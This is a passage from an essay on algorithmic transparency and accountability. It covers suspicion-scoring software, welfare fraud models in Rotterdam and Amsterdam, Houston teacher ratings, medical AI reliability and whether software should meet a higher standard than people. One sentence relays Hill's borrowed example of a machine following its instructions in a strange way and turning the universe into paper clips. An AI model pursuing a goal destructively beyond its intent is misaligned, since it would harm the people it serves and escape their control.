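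Such software can pick out unusual people only by comparing them with ordinary ones. Suppose an airport searches anyone whose number of flights a year is more than two standard deviations above the average. Travellers average four flights, with a standard deviation of two, so a man who flies ten times is three standard deviations above the average and gets searched. The airport then adds its frequent flyers to the data, which raises the average to seven and the standard deviation to three. The man still flies ten times a year, but he is now only one standard deviation above the average and is not searched. Whether he is searched therefore depends on other people's data as well as his own.

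Matzner argues that requests for transparency assume people have a standard for judging what they will see. He says no such standard exists for suspicion, because the idea of who is suspicious comes from the same data and algorithms. He would therefore ask whether anyone should make these judgments, who gains power from them and what justifies that power. He accepts that opening black boxes is useful, but only as part of this larger inquiry. His claim about standards goes too far for some predictions, since researchers can compare a reoffending score with later arrests, even though arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. The claim is more convincing for terrorism, where researchers have very few cases to check against.

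Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, go further and call it a category mistake to look for political meaning inside a program. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of such a mistake is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. Longo and Kudina think people make political sense of software by using it, arguing about it and finding ways around it, even if the code stays secret. Ride-share drivers, for instance, have developed tactics for exploiting Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

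Drivers can learn from prices that change often, but a welfare recipient in Rotterdam who was invited to a check once had nothing to compare it with. Reporters had to run the city's model to find its penalty for speaking Dutch poorly. Longo and Kudina are right that the code did not settle whether such a penalty was acceptable, but people could hardly debate it before somebody had found it.

The main objection to looking at the whole arrangement is that if everyone contributed to a decision, nobody may have to answer for it. In Houston, SAS, the district, the school board and classroom supervisors all had a part in a teacher's appraisal. A teacher who knew what each of them did would still need to know whom to challenge, because the law can hold one party responsible for a decision that many helped to produce. The judge focused on the district because it was the public body taking away teachers'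 jobs. Matzner's question about power is a good starting point for identifying the responsible party, since the organization that can act on a score can usually also decide not to.

### Looking as far as the question requires

Another answer is that where to stop depends on who is asking and why. Three people might investigate the telephone company that refused Mira a contract:

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it | What can stay closed |
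|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Did a wrong entry cause my refusal? | Her data, and a second run with the entry corrected | The rest of the formula |
| An auditor | Does the company wrongly refuse migrants more often? | Decisions and later payment records for many customers | The program's code |
| An engineer | Why did the model get worse last month? | The code, the latest data and the previous version | The reasons for each past refusal |

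Even one person's question can have several answers. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) draws on research showing that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect to hear only the important causes. If Mira asks why the company refused her but accepted a neighbour with the same two late payments, the answer is that the neighbour has lived at his address for ten years. If she asks why it accepted a colleague who also moved last year, the answer is that the colleague has no late payments. Both answers are true, so Mira needs to say whom she is comparing herself with.

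The purpose also affects who should see the material. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including gaming and the loss of a company's lead over competitors, which came up in the Houston case, and the exposure of private details in published data. All three are much weaker if only an auditor bound by confidentiality sees the material. Another objection is that sophisticated algorithms stay opaque even after disclosure. How serious this is depends on the question, because the auditor in the table does not have to follow the calculation.

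Somebody still has to decide which questions count. The telephone company could decide that customers want to know how to improve their scores, and tell Mira to stay at her address for three more years. But she may be asking whether it is fair for a rule to penalize people for moving. If the company chooses the question, it can answer truthfully and still avoid her complaint.

An investigator can also miss a problem because she did not think to ask about it, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check's growing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Letting more people propose questions helps, as it did when the city's Participation Council objected to the use of age. The law already requires some questions to be asked, such as whether a person's data are correct. Beyond those, people have to argue about what to investigate before an expert can say how far to look, so Matzner's question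 of who has the power to decide applies here too.

### Relying on a good record

Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may believe a model's results if the model is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, called computational reliabilism, the hospital does not have to make its skin cancer model readable. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model, for example from testing it on new pictures that doctors have already diagnosed.

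Medicine has often relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. Some treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved the theory. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among these people than in the comparison group.

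If readable models are less accurate, patients may die when a hospital insists on using one. Some writers have therefore called the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One possible reply is to compare the accuracy of doctor and model together, since the doctor decides what to do with the result. Suppose an opaque model is right in 92 of 100 cases and doctors follow it every time. A readable model is right in 90, but doctors can see when it relies on something irrelevant, and they correct five of its ten mistakes without adding new ones. Together, the doctors and the readable model are right in 95 cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximate explanations of black boxes can make doctors and models more accurate together.

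A more serious problem is that the test may measure the wrong thing. Suppose doctors have labelled 1,000 pictures and got 100 of them wrong. A model that copies the doctors' labels, mistakes included, scores 100 per cent, although it is right in only 900 cases. A perfect model would score 90 per cent. If the hospital chose by this test, it would buy the worse model. It could find the mistake by examining tissue samples from the patients, which do not depend on how the doctors read the pictures.

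Doboszewski and Elder want astronomers to check opaque models independently in this way, and think that such checks leave little need to make the models explainable. Black hole imaging is a hard test of this idea because radio telescopes record only scattered samples of the signal, and many different images fit the same samples. Astronomers have to add assumptions to choose among them. If methods with different assumptions produce similar images, the result is less likely to reflect one method's bias. But Doboszewski and Elder warn that a machine learning model can reproduce the bias of the simulations used to build it, much as the skin cancer model reproduces the doctors' mistakes.

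Rotterdam had no independent record of who had broken the rules, and Houston had no independent record of which teachers taught well. Both could have compared the scores with later scores or other officials' opinions, but even a close match would not have shown that the scores were right.

Even a reliable result is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose a model correctly finds that a singer has throat cancer, and the operation most likely to save her would also damage her voice. She and her doctor still have to decide whether she should have it. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliable knowledge, though necessary, is not sufficient to justify a doctor's action, and they want doctors to deliberate about the results. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap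 between justified belief and justified action.

A model's good average performance also does not show whether it was wrong about a particular person. It may give a school district a reason to use the model's ratings, but it does not help a wrongly rated teacher show that her rating is a mistake.

### Asking no more than we ask of people

Zerilli and his co-authors doubt that people are much easier to understand than software. The reasons a judge gives for a ruling may not be the ones that moved her. The research they review suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. People also accept poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people waiting to use a photocopier were more likely to let someone go first if she said she had to make copies, although everyone in the queue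 had to do the same.

Zerilli and his co-authors then ask what kind of explanation people normally give. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends understand her decision without knowing anything about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Zerilli and his co-authors think that software which makes or supports such decisions should give explanations at a similar level. A car insurer might tell a driver how much her night driving counted against her, or how much less of it would have qualified her for the lowest price. It might also describe a similar customer who had an accident, though the driver could reasonably reply that she is a different person.

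They want strict, regular checks on high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a program makes them. They would also accept a higher standard for software that became much more accurate and less biased than people. They object to laws and guidelines that require a view of a program's internal workings when nobody would require the same of an official.

Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. This may explain the double standard, but it does not settle whether there are good reasons for it.

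Hill offers such a reason in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts that people may be as opaque as software, but argues that their opacity is safer because it is stable and much the same from one person to the next. Human prejudice follows familiar patterns, he argues, whereas software changes quickly, uses varied data and goals, and may discriminate in new and better hidden ways. In his most extreme example, taken from writers who think AI could destroy humanity, a machine might find a strange way of following its instructions and turn the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, but for two specific kinds of situation.

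The Amsterdam case partly supports both sides. Smart Check's bias changed direction in the pilot, which looks like the instability Hill describes, although the applicants or the investigators may have caused the change. But someone expecting familiar prejudices against migrants would not have predicted the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals either.

A human official can also answer questions that nobody anticipated. If a caseworker calls a recipient uncooperative, the recipient can ask what she means, explain that he missed an appointment because he was in hospital, and ask whether that changes anything. They share enough concepts to have this argument. A scoring model can take the hospital stay into account only if it has an input for it. But some other questions are easier to answer with a model. An auditor can test whether a recipient's sex affected the score by changing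 that input and running the model again. She can't rerun a caseworker's decision this way, because the caseworker can't forget the recipient's sex.

A further objection is that a model used by many organisations can repeat the same mistake in all of them. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one reliable applicant in 8,000 will be refused by all three. If they use the same score and cut-off, they make the same mistakes, and all three will refuse one in 20. Each lender's error rate is 5 per cent in both cases, but a reliable applicant who applies to all three is 400 times as likely to be refused by all of them when they share a score and cut-off.

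Zerilli and his co-authors answer a similar objection by saying that some people's decisions also affect millions, and that a wider impact simply means higher stakes. The reply is fair, but it concedes most of what the critics want. If a widely shared score raises the stakes, the strict standard will cover many more programs than loan officers, even though the rule is the same for both.

Applying the human standard would not have helped the Houston school district either. A head teacher who dismissed a teacher on a consultant's advice, and said the consultant would not reveal his calculations, would not have given an acceptable reason. If a clerk had added up the marks by hand, the dismissed teacher could reasonably have asked to see the sum. People have to show their arithmetic when a decision depends on it, even though they do not normally have to explain how their neurons produced it.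 The comparison with people can therefore support disclosing a calculation as well as withholding it.

### Where the answers conflict

Many of these proposals are compatible. A hospital can check its model's track record, give patients the kind of reasons a doctor would give, and let the public debate whether it should use the model. The disagreements begin when someone claims that one of these is enough.

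One disagreement is over what counts as understanding a system. Durán and Jongsma believe that no one can follow an opaque model's calculation, so a doctor has to rely on it without understanding how it works. Zerilli and his co-authors think that someone who knows which factors counted, and how much, knows about as much as people usually know about each other's decisions. Matzner would say that someone who could predict every police threat score but did not know what officers do with them had missed the most important part. These views conflict less if understanding always means understanding something in particular. The doctor, the person with a score and the citizen may each know what they need and still be unable to answer the others' questions.

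They also disagree about whom an explanation is for. If the aim is reliability, a competent authority could inspect a credit score in private and report that it works. That would not satisfy Zerilli and his co-authors, who want reasons the person affected can use. It would not satisfy Matzner either, because it leaves out the many people whose data help define who is normal and who is suspicious. In the Austrian case, the CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation but let a court or authority see trade secrets that might be withheld from her.

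The hardest disagreement is over whether a good record of accuracy can replace reasons for decisions, and it is partly a question of fact. Suppose one system makes four mistakes in 100 decisions and gives no reasons. Another makes six, but its reasons let people get three of those mistakes corrected on appeal, which leaves three. An organization that cares only about accuracy should choose the system that gives reasons.

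If the system without reasons still made fewer mistakes after appeals, the choice would depend on the relationship between the person and whoever uses the system. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, so she could sensibly prefer the more accurate model, even without an explanation. But a school district can dismiss a teacher against her will, so even if she accepts that its scores are usually right, she may still ask the district to show that hers is.
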